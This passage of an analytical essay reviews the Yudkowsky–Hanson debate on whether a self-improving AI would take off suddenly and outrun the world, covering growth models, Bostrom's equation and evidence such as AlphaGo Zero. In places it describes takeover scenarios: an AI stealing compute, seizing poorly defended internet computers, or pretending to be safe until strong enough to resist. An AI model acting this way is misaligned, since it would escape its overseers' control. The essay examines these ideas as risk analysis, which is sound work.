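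Yudkowsky wrote that if the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. An overall *k* only about 0.6% higher would thus have made the doubling 1,200 times as fast. Anyone who extended the graph from those 28 minutes would have missed this danger, but Fermi could foresee it because he knew how neutrons behaved.

In the comparison, an AI that must wait for new chip factories to improve again is like a pile that depends on late neutrons. An AI that can rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on existing computers, can reinvest its gains at once. If those immediate gains more than reproduce themselves, the AI can keep improving without waiting for new factories.

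Yudkowsky said that he was not arguing by analogy, and the comparison would be a poor argument if he were. It does show that a process's behaviour can change abruptly when one underlying number rises smoothly. But Fermi had calculated beforehand roughly which layer of bricks would take the pile's *k* past 1, and nobody can do that for an AI. The pile's *k* also stayed constant while the neutrons multiplied, whereas an AI's *k* might fall as the AI used up the easy improvements. Self-improvement could then stall even if *k* started above 1.

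### How narrow is the keyhole?

*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), posted on 2 December, makes a more general argument that does not depend on the uranium example. A $100 bond that pays 5% a year earns $250 over fifty years if the owner spends the interest. If the owner reinvests it, the $100 grows to about $1,147. Yudkowsky pointed out that people had already been improving technology at a roughly exponential rate with brains that stayed the same. If the technology they were improving started doing the research, he thought it would be very odd for progress to follow the same curve. He expected it to either peter out or explode. He argued that a soft takeoff would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

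Shulman made a similar argument about emulations, which are computer copies of human brains. Let *s* be the amount of research people and emulations have done on improving emulations, *h* the available hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

ds/dt = h × e

and *e* rises with *s*, because research makes emulations cheaper to run. Shulman argued that steady doubling requires a very specific relationship between the two. With a much weaker one, progress slows to a crawl, while a large increase in hardware can set off an explosion.

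To make the claim easier to judge, suppose that *e* is proportional to some power of *s* and that the first doubling of *s* takes a year.

| Power | Each later doubling takes | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer than the last | 75 years |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 14 years |
| 1 | The same time | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 7% less time | 7½ years |
| 1.5 | 29% less time | 3.3 years |

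Only a power of exactly 1 gives steady doubling, so Yudkowsky's keyhole is, strictly speaking, as narrow as he said. But people living through the thousandfold rise would find powers of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 fairly similar, because growth at a power close to 1 takes a long time to look different from steady doubling. Even at 0.5, progress never stops.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year, so it does not settle the matter in Hanson's favor. If the first doubling takes a week, the three middle rows become fourteen, ten and seven and a half weeks, all of which look like a hard takeoff. The length of the first doubling matters at least as much as the shape of the curve, and the keyhole argument gives no way to estimate it. One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* calls the choice Yudkowsky presents a false dichotomy for roughly this reason, since the growth rate can take any value and no line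 separates fast from slow.

Another commenter, Phil, asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a soft takeoff if he could not predict the trajectory. Yudkowsky replied that you can estimate how narrow a range of paths would make an asteroid hit Earth without knowing its exact path. He argued that human timescales are a small part of the possible range, so an AI would probably improve either too slowly for people to notice or too fast for them to follow. Phil answered that an AI would not start at a random speed, because people would do all the early work on it, perhaps for many years, and it would then depend for a time on the human economy for parts. Phil was arguing only about the first part of a takeoff, and his answer is a good one for that part.

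In a third objection, the commenter guessed that the AI's program would be small and already well optimized, and that its "mind" would be a vast set of numbers and connections produced by learning, as in a neural network. An AI might understand its program perfectly without knowing how to improve those numbers. Later AI systems have turned out much like this. The objection makes it less likely that an AI could improve itself just by reading its own source code, but another reader pointed out that if an AI can design a better AI, it hardly matters whether the new one counts as the same AI.

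### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson thought that the world already had plenty of experience with such loops, because people use tools to make better tools. In his opening post he asked readers to imagine being venture capitalists. A company called UberTool wants millions to push a set of tools through rapid rounds of mutual improvement. It plans to keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, he wrote, and no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

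The next day Hanson offered a real case, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and he led a skilled team that did so for years. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Few people had seen so early what computers could do, and his team used its own tools to make better ones. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. He concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

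Yudkowsky, who titled a post of 26 November "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", found it "flabbergasting" that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI. He replied in *Recursion, Magic* that a computer might make someone 10% better at certain problems, but the mouse did not design better mice. People still had to do most of the work, so *k* stayed below 1. The outcome might have been different if every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

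Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that he was counting only the gains people could reinvest in further gains. Programmers had been using editors to write better editors for decades, and some still preferred Emacs, which dates from the 1970s. In another comment, Yudkowsky was asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as recursive, when many earlier inventions had also widened the range of things people could improve.

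Engelbart's career shows that talented people can run a tight loop of self-improvement for years with modest results. It is weaker evidence about a loop that runs without people, because the people in Engelbart's laboratory were the part that did not improve. Hanson's explanation for the failure is a stronger argument, because if better AI also depends on thousands of small discoveries, an AI would have to make them too, and some would need the slow experiments that More had pointed to in 1998.

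### Had anyone tested the theory?

In June, Hanson had complained that Yudkowsky was relying on a new and untested theory. He preferred ideas from the study of innovation and economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tried out over decades. He also tried to test the theory, in a post included in their book. If changes to the search process matter most, he reasoned, growth should have sped up most when natural selection and human culture began, and next most with cells and sex, and later with writing and science.

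The record did not fit Yudkowsky's theory well. Hanson listed five dramatic events from the fossil record, from the first cells about 3.8 billion years ago to the first multicellular animals about 600 million years ago. At most two of them belonged in the second group and none in the first. In more recent history, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry seemed to have raised growth rates by similar factors, although he took Yudkowsky's theory to imply that the arrival of humans should have raised them by far the most. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote was little help to farmers.

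Yudkowsky replied in November that it had not occurred to him to derive such predictions, and that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. In his example, a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy but hunts 20% better. It may replace the old kind even as the total number of wolves falls, so someone who only counted wolves would miss the improvement. He also denied that only changes to the search process matter, arguing that an ordinary invention can have huge effects if it opens up many new designs.

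These are fair points about wolves and fossils, but they leave the theory with less support from history. Hanson had already asked in June why a future change to the search process should cause an acceleration if past accelerations did not coincide with such changes.

Yudkowsky said he needed history only for rough predictions. He argued that comparisons with the past break down when something really new happens, and that we can then only reason about the causes and draw the conclusions they overwhelmingly support. For example, he would be "downright indignant" if minds that think a million times faster than human engineers took over their work and progress slowed down.

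Few people would dispute Yudkowsky's claim that machine intelligence would speed up progress, and Hanson expected it too. They disagreed about how much, and Yudkowsky had said that his theory was too weak to give numbers. Vinge's 1993 comparison between people and natural selection also left out how much faster progress would become.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson saw the past as a series of long periods of steady growth, separated by rare jumps to a much faster rate. He counted perhaps four such jumps, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Based on these, he thought another jump might already be overdue, and would be substantially overdue in a century. The change would take a few years at most. The economy would then double every week to every month, though Yudkowsky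 cites a slower range of a month to a year from Hanson's 1998 work.

An economy that doubles every month becomes about 4,000 times as large in a year. At 3% annual growth, the same increase would take about 280 years. The monthly doubling would be fast, but it would happen across the whole economy.

Hanson thought brain emulations would probably start the shift to faster economic growth. Investors would fund many attempts to copy a human brain, and one would eventually work. Engineers would then cut the cost of running it by several orders of magnitude, finding the easy savings first and harder ones later. Once emulations cost less than human wages, they would spread through the economy and speed up research, and growth would settle at the new rate. A still faster rate might follow within a few years.

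Shulman doubted that it would settle. Hanson had written that the remaining problems in designing minds would be very hard, although such a rich society might solve them. Shulman asked him to imagine an expert who could study for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies that each think a thousand times faster than a person. In one month those copies would do more than 80 million years of thinking. Shulman asked whether Hanson really believed that they could not design a superhuman AI in that time.

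In his guest post, Miller described more gradual early stages. The first emulation might run on billions of dollars' worth of rented computers and think at a tenth of human speed. Since hardware was getting steadily cheaper, everyone would know that affordable emulations were coming, and that expectation would change the world years before emulations took over the economy. Miller did not find this reassuring, because he thought governments would probably respond with a dangerous race.

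Yudkowsky's main complaint was that Hanson predicted the same doubling time whatever the next great invention turned out to be. Yudkowsky guessed that a series of drugs that each added five IQ points might bring the doubling time down to about seven years, but he saw no reason for it to stop at a month if the invention were a superintelligent AI with nanotechnology. Hanson replied that his estimate covered all the possible inventions together, and that he had never claimed they would have equal effects. That makes the forecast more defensible but less useful for predicting what a self-improving AI would do.

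The growth forecast also rests on at most four jumps, some known only from fossils. Hanson himself saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain emulation. This weakens Hanson's account of how the transition would begin more than it weakens the growth forecast, which did not depend on any particular technology.

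Yudkowsky once joked that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Hanson agreed and thought this supported his own side. In his view, if most bursts of self-improvement were slow enough to be ordinary investments, Yudkowsky needed to give a reason to expect AI to be an exception.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

By 2013 Yudkowsky was describing the disagreement in terms closer to Hanson's. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats an AI as an investor that spends its thinking power on getting more of it, for example by improving its algorithms or acquiring faster computers. The central question is how large the returns are. He quoted a version by the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked whether a given increase in intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems the improved mind can design.

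The paper uses *k* to set out three possible answers:

| | Returns | Reason to believe it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | *k* below 1 | Most problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance | Smarter AI is not worth its cost, and life goes on much as before |
| Combustion | *k* slightly above 1 | A world full of clever people reinvesting their discoveries has grown roughly exponentially | AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy |
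| Explosion | Prompt *k* well above 1 | People could never reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, but an AI could | One AI improves quickly on existing computers, then builds advanced technology of its own |

Self-improvement fizzles if, for example, the return on thinking is the natural logarithm of the amount invested. An AI that invests 1,000 units of thought gets back about 6.9. If it adds these to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets back about 6.91, so the return barely grows from one round to the next.

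Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view roughly to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed that he held it. Yudkowsky still argued for an explosion, but he now wanted people on every side to write down their curves and say which facts about human evolution, computer chips or chess programs would prove them wrong. This largely addressed Hanson's complaint that the theory was untested, although Yudkowsky had only proposed a test and not yet carried it out.

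Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns as an open problem, and in *New report*, the post announcing the paper, he hoped that economists would work on it. Thirteen years later, Ord was still analysing how Good's loop would behave under different assumptions.

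## Would one project outrun the rest of the world?

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the takeoff happened inside one project, and Hanson found this harder to believe than its speed. He expected machine intelligence to make the whole economy grow far faster, but he couldn't see how a small team with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would get so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over.

In November 2008 Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's argument as he understood it, in a post the two later reprinted. A machine can rewrite all of its own code, so it should be able to improve itself faster than a human brain can. A system that grows faster eventually wins, however far behind it starts. If its growth advantage is large enough, a single computer could go from less than human intelligence to taking over the world in a few days. Yudkowsky preferred to frame the argument in terms of recursion,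 but Hanson's version shows more clearly that the outcome depends on the difference between two growth rates.

Suppose a project starts with a thousandth of the research ability of the rest of the world and doubles its ability every month. If everyone else doubles theirs once a year, the project catches up in about eleven months. If everyone else doubles every two months, catching up takes about twenty. If everyone else grows as fast as the project, it stays at a thousandth of their ability, however fast both grow. Rapid AI improvement therefore does not by itself imply that one AI will pull ahead. That conclusion also requires a reason why the gains would stay inside the project.

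### What makes a lead large or small

Hanson approached the question as an economist would approach any race between firms. Several companies are developing the next lawnmower or mobile phone. How much better will the best one be than the second best, or than the average? He listed fifteen things that affect the answer, including these:

| Factor | Effect on the winner's lead | Reason |
|---|---|---|
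| Lumpy design | Larger | Quality depends on a few crucial choices, which one team may get right and the others wrong |
| Cumulative advantage | Larger | Each win makes the next one easier |
| Grabbing resources first | Larger | The first to seize something valuable can hold it for less than it is worth |
| Long effort before any comparison | Larger | Teams have more time to drift apart |
| Information leaks | Smaller | Rivals copy the best design |
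| Shared standards | Smaller | Rivals can understand and use whatever leaks |
| Interdependence | Smaller | A winner that buys parts from others passes some of its gains on to them |

When more teams compete, the best is usually closer to the second best but further above the average. The top two can therefore be in a close race that seems hopeless to the other teams.

The list gives no weights, so Hanson used history as a rough guide. The ancestor of all life on Earth seems to have wiped out every other form of life at the time. Farming and industry produced much smaller leads, which he thought was mainly because information had come to spread more easily between rivals. Chimpanzees could not copy human inventions, but farmers could copy their neighbours. He expected AI projects to be more like farmers, since their developers would share languages and many tools.

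Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added more. One was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's laboratory did not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea, and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than people with good tools.

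Yudkowsky also pointed out that any number of people can use a good design at once, but not the same computer. An AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs. He also expected projects to share less if they wanted different things from AI and believed the first to finish would win everything, whereas Engelbart had no such reason to keep the mouse from his fellow scientists.

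How long a local takeoff could last also depended on secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote in December 2008 that his main argument would still hold if the takeoff took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky said that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of".

### Content against architecture

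Whether AI design is lumpy depends on what intelligence consists of. Hanson thought it was mostly *content*, the huge stock of facts, skills and specialized methods that a mind or a society has accumulated. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly *architecture*, the general design that lets a mind learn this content, and that good architecture came from a few deep insights. A small team might find a few insights before anyone else, but it could hardly produce most of the world's useful content.

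They argued about this in discussing Cyc, Lenat's attempt to enter human knowledge into a computer by hand. A Cyc entry might record that a person called Bob was an engineer, and the program could draw conclusions from millions of such entries. Hanson found the approach promising. He accepted Lenat's view that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little, and he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge.

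Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing every English word in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would play just as well. Cyc would still handle some simple logic and perhaps the number four, but he thought readers were supplying the rest of its apparent knowledge from their own understanding of the words.

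They also disagreed about the comparison with apes. Yudkowsky pointed out that a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and concluded that better architecture accounted for most of the difference in ability. Hanson replied that the change in the brain mattered because it let people pass on what they learned. He thought this gain could happen only once, and that the power of modern people came from what they had learned and passed on since.

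Both accounts fit the same history, since people have both better brains and accumulated culture. They differ on whether an AI with a better design would win without access to what everyone else knows, and Hanson thought it would lose.

### Could AIs trade what they learn?

Yudkowsky argued on 3 December 2008 that AIs could not easily exchange knowledge and improvements, which would have spread the gains from any one of them to the others. Anyone writing a new AI program at the time could get raw data, such as records of chess games, but could not buy ready-made understanding. Even two copies of the same program might have trouble sharing what they learned. If both saw an apple for the first time and formed their own concept of it, each would store its later thoughts about apples in what amounted to a private language. Sharing would be far harder between programs with different designs.

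He thought the same barrier would apply to improvements in the code. An AI can change its own program more easily than it can adapt the change to another AI's program. A few general algorithms might be worth selling, but an AI that could understand and incorporate them would already be able to do AI research. So AIs could end up trading improvements only if none of them had taken off before reaching that level.

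Yudkowsky also doubted that AIs would be specialists that needed to trade. He wrote that the human mind is like an economy, with many parts that contribute to each skill. An AI with human-like ability only in biological research would be as odd as an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

Hanson thought Yudkowsky was mistaking an early stage of AI development for a permanent condition. He argued that nearly every new technology starts in a confusing variety of forms, then settles into one that later seems obvious. People once tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. He wrote that visionaries take incompatible approaches, while commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share sources. He expected AI designs to converge once AI became useful enough to sell, and trade between projects to follow.

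Yudkowsky also argued that even if Hanson was right and AIs traded improvements and took off together, biological humans could not install those improvements. They would be like a country where nobody can invest or adopt new technology. He could then give up the claim that one project wins and still conclude that people lose control, using Hanson's own explanation of why humans left the chimpanzees behind.

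### A race to copy the brain

Hanson predicted a close race to build brain emulations, which he thought were slightly more likely to arrive first than hand-programmed AI. He expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and he expected most to fail within a decade. When one succeeded, investors would put a lot of money into its rivals. Since he couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

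The leader would then start selling emulations as soon as they cost much less than human wages. This would help rivals copy the work, but the revenue would be too large to resist. At the extreme, Hanson thought, a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after starting the Industrial Revolution.

Shulman objected in the comments that a year might be plenty. The leader could choose people who shared its aims, scan them and run millions of copies. Hanson's firms leak because their employees have interests of their own, but the copies would share the leader's aims from the start. The leader could test copies to destruction, compare them with saved versions and restore an earlier one if a copy's aims began to change. A government could use such copies to run its weapons and watch its population. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood this would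 leave the technology with a private firm.

Hanson answered that firms seeking profit would pick people for their sanity and earning power, not for fanatical loyalty. He noted that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. The history of the Manhattan Project also supported Shulman's side. The project leaked to the Soviet Union, with which some of its scientists sympathized, but kept its secrets much better from Nazi Germany.

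Shulman's objection is powerful because it assumes only a modest lead and workers who can be copied, not a deep insight or a takeoff within days. It applies to AI programs as well as to emulations. Whether the copies would stay loyal depends on whether someone has learned to control them.

### From a basement to the whole economy

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. By then, the dispute was associated with the image of a "brain in a box in a basement" that grows until it can out-think all of humanity. Yudkowsky estimated that about ten insights separated existing programs from an AI capable of this, and that only one or two of them might be very important. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post that scores their predictions, includes these and other estimates from the book.

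Yudkowsky argued that other animals had a head start of millions of years on people and still lost because they lacked the human brain's architecture. Hanson asked the audience to imagine a group of humans with somewhat better brains, alone in a forest. He thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it had accumulated much more content. The forest group is a good model of a project that keeps its discoveries secret only if the project also learns nothing from what everyone else publishes.

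After the debate, Hanson added that AI successes come when computers get cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of that year could run a mind about as smart as a person, if someone knew how to write the program, and that even a 1996 desktop might be enough. If he was right, the decisive project would not use enough electricity to draw attention.

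The economist Bryan Caplan sided with Hanson on Econlib (2013). If superintelligence came at all, he expected it to come gradually and in many places. He argued that people with high IQs do not make themselves smarter, even when they study intelligence for a living, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. Several readers replied that people cannot edit their own brains, and that a process can level off far above the human range. Caplan's reasons concern whether intelligence would explode, and they don't support his claim that the gains would be decentralized.

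In 2014 Hanson read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and found the same gap in it. Bostrom compared an AI's progress with two fixed levels, the ability of one person and the combined ability of humanity. Hanson noticed that these levels could stay fixed only if the project shared nothing and everyone else's tools hardly improved. Yet everyone else would be trying just as hard to innovate, with many times the resources, so he asked what could give one small project such a huge advantage.

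Hanson answered with his own comparison, to someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming and that it involved iron and coal. That person might have pictured a single blacksmith forging an industry, but industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson thought intelligence was similar, because it means being good at many mental tasks, each of which depends on many separate parts that somebody has to improve. He wrote that in nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

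This is a good argument that a team would not outrun the rest of the world if it had to improve every part by hand. It is weaker if the team finds a better learning method, since one method might improve thousands of parts at once. Hanson doubted that any such method existed, but three years later Yudkowsky thought DeepMind had found one.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that played the board game Go. Earlier versions had learned partly from the games of human experts. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and learned by playing against itself, and after three days it was better than any person. It was also simpler than the earlier versions, using one neural network instead of two, and it became the strongest version so far.

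Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program played better after its designers discarded all of it. He argued that, on Hanson's view, the need for such accumulated content should have slowed progress. Hanson's view also implied, he said, that a single laboratory would not get far ahead with a simple system, because it would need components from many suppliers. And in about two years, programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human player, without any self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted this and would have lost money betting against it.

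Hanson replied that computer scientists had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting lines to data. He thought AlphaGo Zero was an impressive addition, but that one more tool was little evidence about whether a few such tools would ever be enough to run an economy. In his experience, people solved most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and managing the complexity was the hard part. He conceded that neither view could easily be proven wrong.

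The two had had a version of this argument before, after an earlier AI success at Go. In *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson compared a Go program to a product and a human-level AI to a nation. He argued that a firm can do well with a small, secretive team and one big idea, but a nation would badly harm itself by shutting out foreign ideas, and no single invention changes its wealth very much. Because an AI able to do nearly every mental task in the economy would be as broad in scope as a nation, he expected it to need the work of a great many teams.

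He also said he would change his mind if data on many software projects showed that some kinds of AI depended on unusually large and general innovations by small teams. One reader offered a tiny sample from Arimaa, another board game. The program that beat its human champions had gained about 400 rating points in a year. Two changes were worth about 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and many small ones supplied the rest. The two largest changes would account for about 40% of the gain, so the example partly supports both sides.

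AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can do without human knowledge when it can practise without limit and find out at once whether it won. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go was a closed system of this kind, but answered that people had still needed centuries to learn it. However, a program cannot practise running a hospital or negotiating a treaty millions of times, so the result doesn't settle how often human knowledge is needed.

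### What happened next

The systems that came closest to general intelligence in the following years were language models such as GPT-4 and its rivals, which developers trained on a large share of everything people have written. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that Google's report on its PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for work on the data, more than for the architecture. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game much messier than Go, also needed human games to get started.

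Hanson was right that content would matter a great deal, but wrong about how AIs would get it. Instead of importing Cyc, developers gave a general learning program raw text, and it learned the content from that. This is closer to what Yudkowsky meant when he said that intelligence was about learning rather than knowing. The use of text matters to the dispute over locality because much of it was open to anyone who could collect it, so a project could not keep it to itself as it might keep an insight.

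Hanson was more clearly right about computing power. The amount that developers used for their largest training runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and the increase was nearly always important to the results. Even start-ups that try to be frugal now buy machines that would have beaten any supercomputer of 2008. The researchers who built the leading models all needed data centres. A defender of Yudkowsky can say that better researchers would have needed less computing power, and perhaps they would.

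But large costs could also make the race less close, because they keep most competitors out. It follows from Hanson's own list that the leader's advantage over the runner-up tends to grow when there are fewer competitors or their resources differ more.

Designs converged much as Hanson had predicted. Most leading systems came to use the transformer, a type of neural network, and an improvement to it could help with speech and images as well as text. It is less clear whether AIs can trade what they have learned. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also awards this point to Hanson, because developers can reuse parts of one network in another and sometimes merge two networks by averaging their numbers. Some commenters would have given it to Yudkowsky, pointing out that developers mostly train each new model from scratch and that averaging works only between models that shared their early training.

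The commenters have a good case if trading means moving knowledge directly from one model to another. But another commenter mentioned a cruder method, already popular with hobbyists, of training smaller models on examples written by GPT-4. This lets a rival copy what a model does without understanding how the model stores it. Such copying may shrink a project's lead as much as the trade that Yudkowsky thought impossible.

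Overall, the post gives Hanson a slight advantage, but the result depends on how much weight each prediction gets, and some of his misses were large. The most important was his prediction that emulations of human brains would come before advanced AI. AI has advanced rapidly, while emulations look about as distant as they did in 2008. This undermines his main reason for expecting every project to follow roughly the same path, although the paths turned out to be similar anyway.

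Hanson's view of when human-level AI would arrive also looks poor. In 2017 he still thought it might take centuries at past rates of progress. His advice in September 2019 made sense only if there was plenty of time left. He argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was the wrong time to put much effort into the risks, because people would know more later and had other uses for the resources.

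AI came from a handful of companies whose systems could each do a wide range of tasks, not from a large market of specialists that each supplied a few skills. Yudkowsky later said GPT-3 showed he had been more right than he expected, because such a simple design could do so much. According to the 2023 post, his side of the debate clearly predicted that systems would be broad, but did not clearly predict that they would be simple.

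Several companies built such systems, which fits Hanson's picture better than one of a single project leaving everyone else behind. But this is evidence about companies whose researchers are mostly people. People publish papers, change employers and talk to their friends, which helps rivals catch up. If AIs did the research, a company could keep its best researchers on its own computers and never release them. Shulman's loyal copies would then be a better comparison than Hanson's farmers.

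Hanson could answer that rivals would have AI researchers nearly as good, so everyone would speed up together. Even then, a rival a few weeks behind would trail by more in capability than it would today, unless it also caught up faster. Comparing released models would be a poor way to measure a lead that a company chose to hide.

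## Which parts of the case for AI risk depended on a sudden takeoff?

Between 2010 and 2014, the idea of an intelligence explosion moved from blogs and mailing lists into academic writing. David Chalmers argued for it in 2010 using programming ability instead of intelligence. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to a critical review of Bostrom's book, quotes the main passage. Chalmers supposed that people can create systems that program better than people do, and that those systems can create still better programmers. He argued that if other reasoning abilities improve along with programming, they should all "explode" unless something gets in the way. He gave no timetable in this passage.

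Other writers gave a timescale, though a vague one. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, described a chain of events leading "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to AI far more capable than humanity as a whole. Anna Salamon, who worked at the Singularity Institute, the next year published a short survey of the case with Luke Muehlhauser under almost the same title. Muehlhauser and Helm reduced the danger to two conditions: a self-improving AI becomes too powerful for people to stop, and its goals differ from theirs. Neither condition specifies how long the AI takes to become that powerful.

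Bostrom's *Superintelligence* set out the case at much greater length in 2014, and most later arguments about whether AI risk depends on a sudden takeoff are about this book.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom described the speed of a takeoff with one equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of design work going into the system, weighted by the quality of that work. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. If a team puts in 100 days of work a month and each point of improvement takes 20 days of work, the system gains five points a month.

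What happens next depends on who does the work and whether each point takes more work than the last. The table assumes that a self-improving AI gets work done in proportion to its capability.

| As the system improves, recalcitrance... | People do the work at a steady rate | The AI does all the work |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to capability | Progress slows down | Steady gains, with no acceleration |
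| Stays the same | Steady gains | Exponential growth |
| Falls in inverse proportion to capability | Exponential growth | Growth runs away and would become infinite on a definite date |

Handing the work to the AI speeds up progress in every row, but it leads to an explosion only if recalcitrance does not rise too steeply. In the top row, an AI that becomes ten times as capable faces a problem ten times as hard, so its rate of progress stays the same.

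Bostrom worked through the middle and bottom rows. For the bottom row, he supposed that steady human effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. At the crossover, the AI contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else does. Its next doubling takes seven and a half months, and within 18 months of the crossover it is more than a thousand times as capable.

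He thought physical limits would keep an AI's intelligence from becoming infinite, and he offered both cases only as illustrations. Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who wrote the review, objected that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity. MIRI replied that this was a simplification and that Bostrom's conclusion did not depend on it.

A more serious problem is that the 18-month doubling implies falling recalcitrance only if the amount of work stays constant, and the computer industry has put more and more resources into improving chips. If the work had also doubled every 18 months, the same record would imply constant recalcitrance, which gives exponential growth but no runaway. According to a summary of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad goes further, arguing that better hardware has brought smaller and smaller gains in intelligence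 over the last fifty years, so recalcitrance has probably been rising.

These objections weaken the runaway case but don't rule out a fast takeoff. Exponential growth can be very fast if the doubling time is short, and Bostrom thought the doubling time might be seconds in some scenarios. The equation shows what a fast takeoff would require, but the two quantities in it still have to be estimated.

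### Would AI get easier to improve at the human level?

Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff relied partly on the possibility that AI would become easier to improve just as it reached the human level.

One was that an AI could learn quickly by reading. He imagined a system that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at computer speed. It could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks, and would then know far more than any person.

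Another was that the program's owners could buy more computers. If it ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would let them run it on thousands of times as much hardware. Bostrom noted that this would work less well for a program that already needed a supercomputer.

He also considered the possibility that AI might be missing one crucial insight. Once somebody had it, an AI system might go from below human level to far above it without passing through the levels in between.

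Readers discussed these reasons in the comments on *Superintelligence 6*. One asked why an AI that could read so fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Similarly, its developers would probably have already bought plenty of hardware if it was cheap and useful. Another commenter suggested that a less intelligent system might be unable to read at all, but conceded that someone would then have to explain why that ability appeared so suddenly. One reader thought a crucial insight was conceivable, but that such insights were rare in large projects and no more likely for AI than for anything else.

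The first two objections have held up well. Language models had learned from much of human writing, and needed data centres, long before they could do everything a person can, so the gains Bostrom expected from reading and from cheap extra hardware were mostly used up early. A missing insight is still possible, but Bostrom's book gives no reason to think it likely.

Bostrom borrowed another argument from Yudkowsky. A "village idiot" and Einstein are close together on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, though people think of them as opposite extremes. An AI might spend years below the human range, looking merely stupid, and then cross the whole range in a month. That would surprise people even if the AI improved at a constant rate. But the argument only covers the human range, and an AI as capable as Einstein is still a long way from one that can overpower everyone.

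Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, though he did not rule out a slow one. By his definitions, a moderate takeoff could last years.

### A jump, or only speed?

Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) identified three features of the book's argument: AI with the wrong goals as the source of the danger, the assumption that capabilities will jump sharply and discontinuously, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. Adamczewski wrote the piece while working on AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and credited many of its ideas to the researcher Ben Garfinkel.

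Adamczewski thought three important claims depended on a sudden takeoff: that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that developers could not solve the problem by trial and error, and that an AI would probably pretend to be safe until it was strong enough to stop. He pointed out that Christiano and Grace had dropped the assumption of a sudden takeoff but still worried about AI with the wrong goals. They had made their case in much less detail than Bostrom, and Adamczewski wanted people who worked on AI risk to say which argument motivated them.

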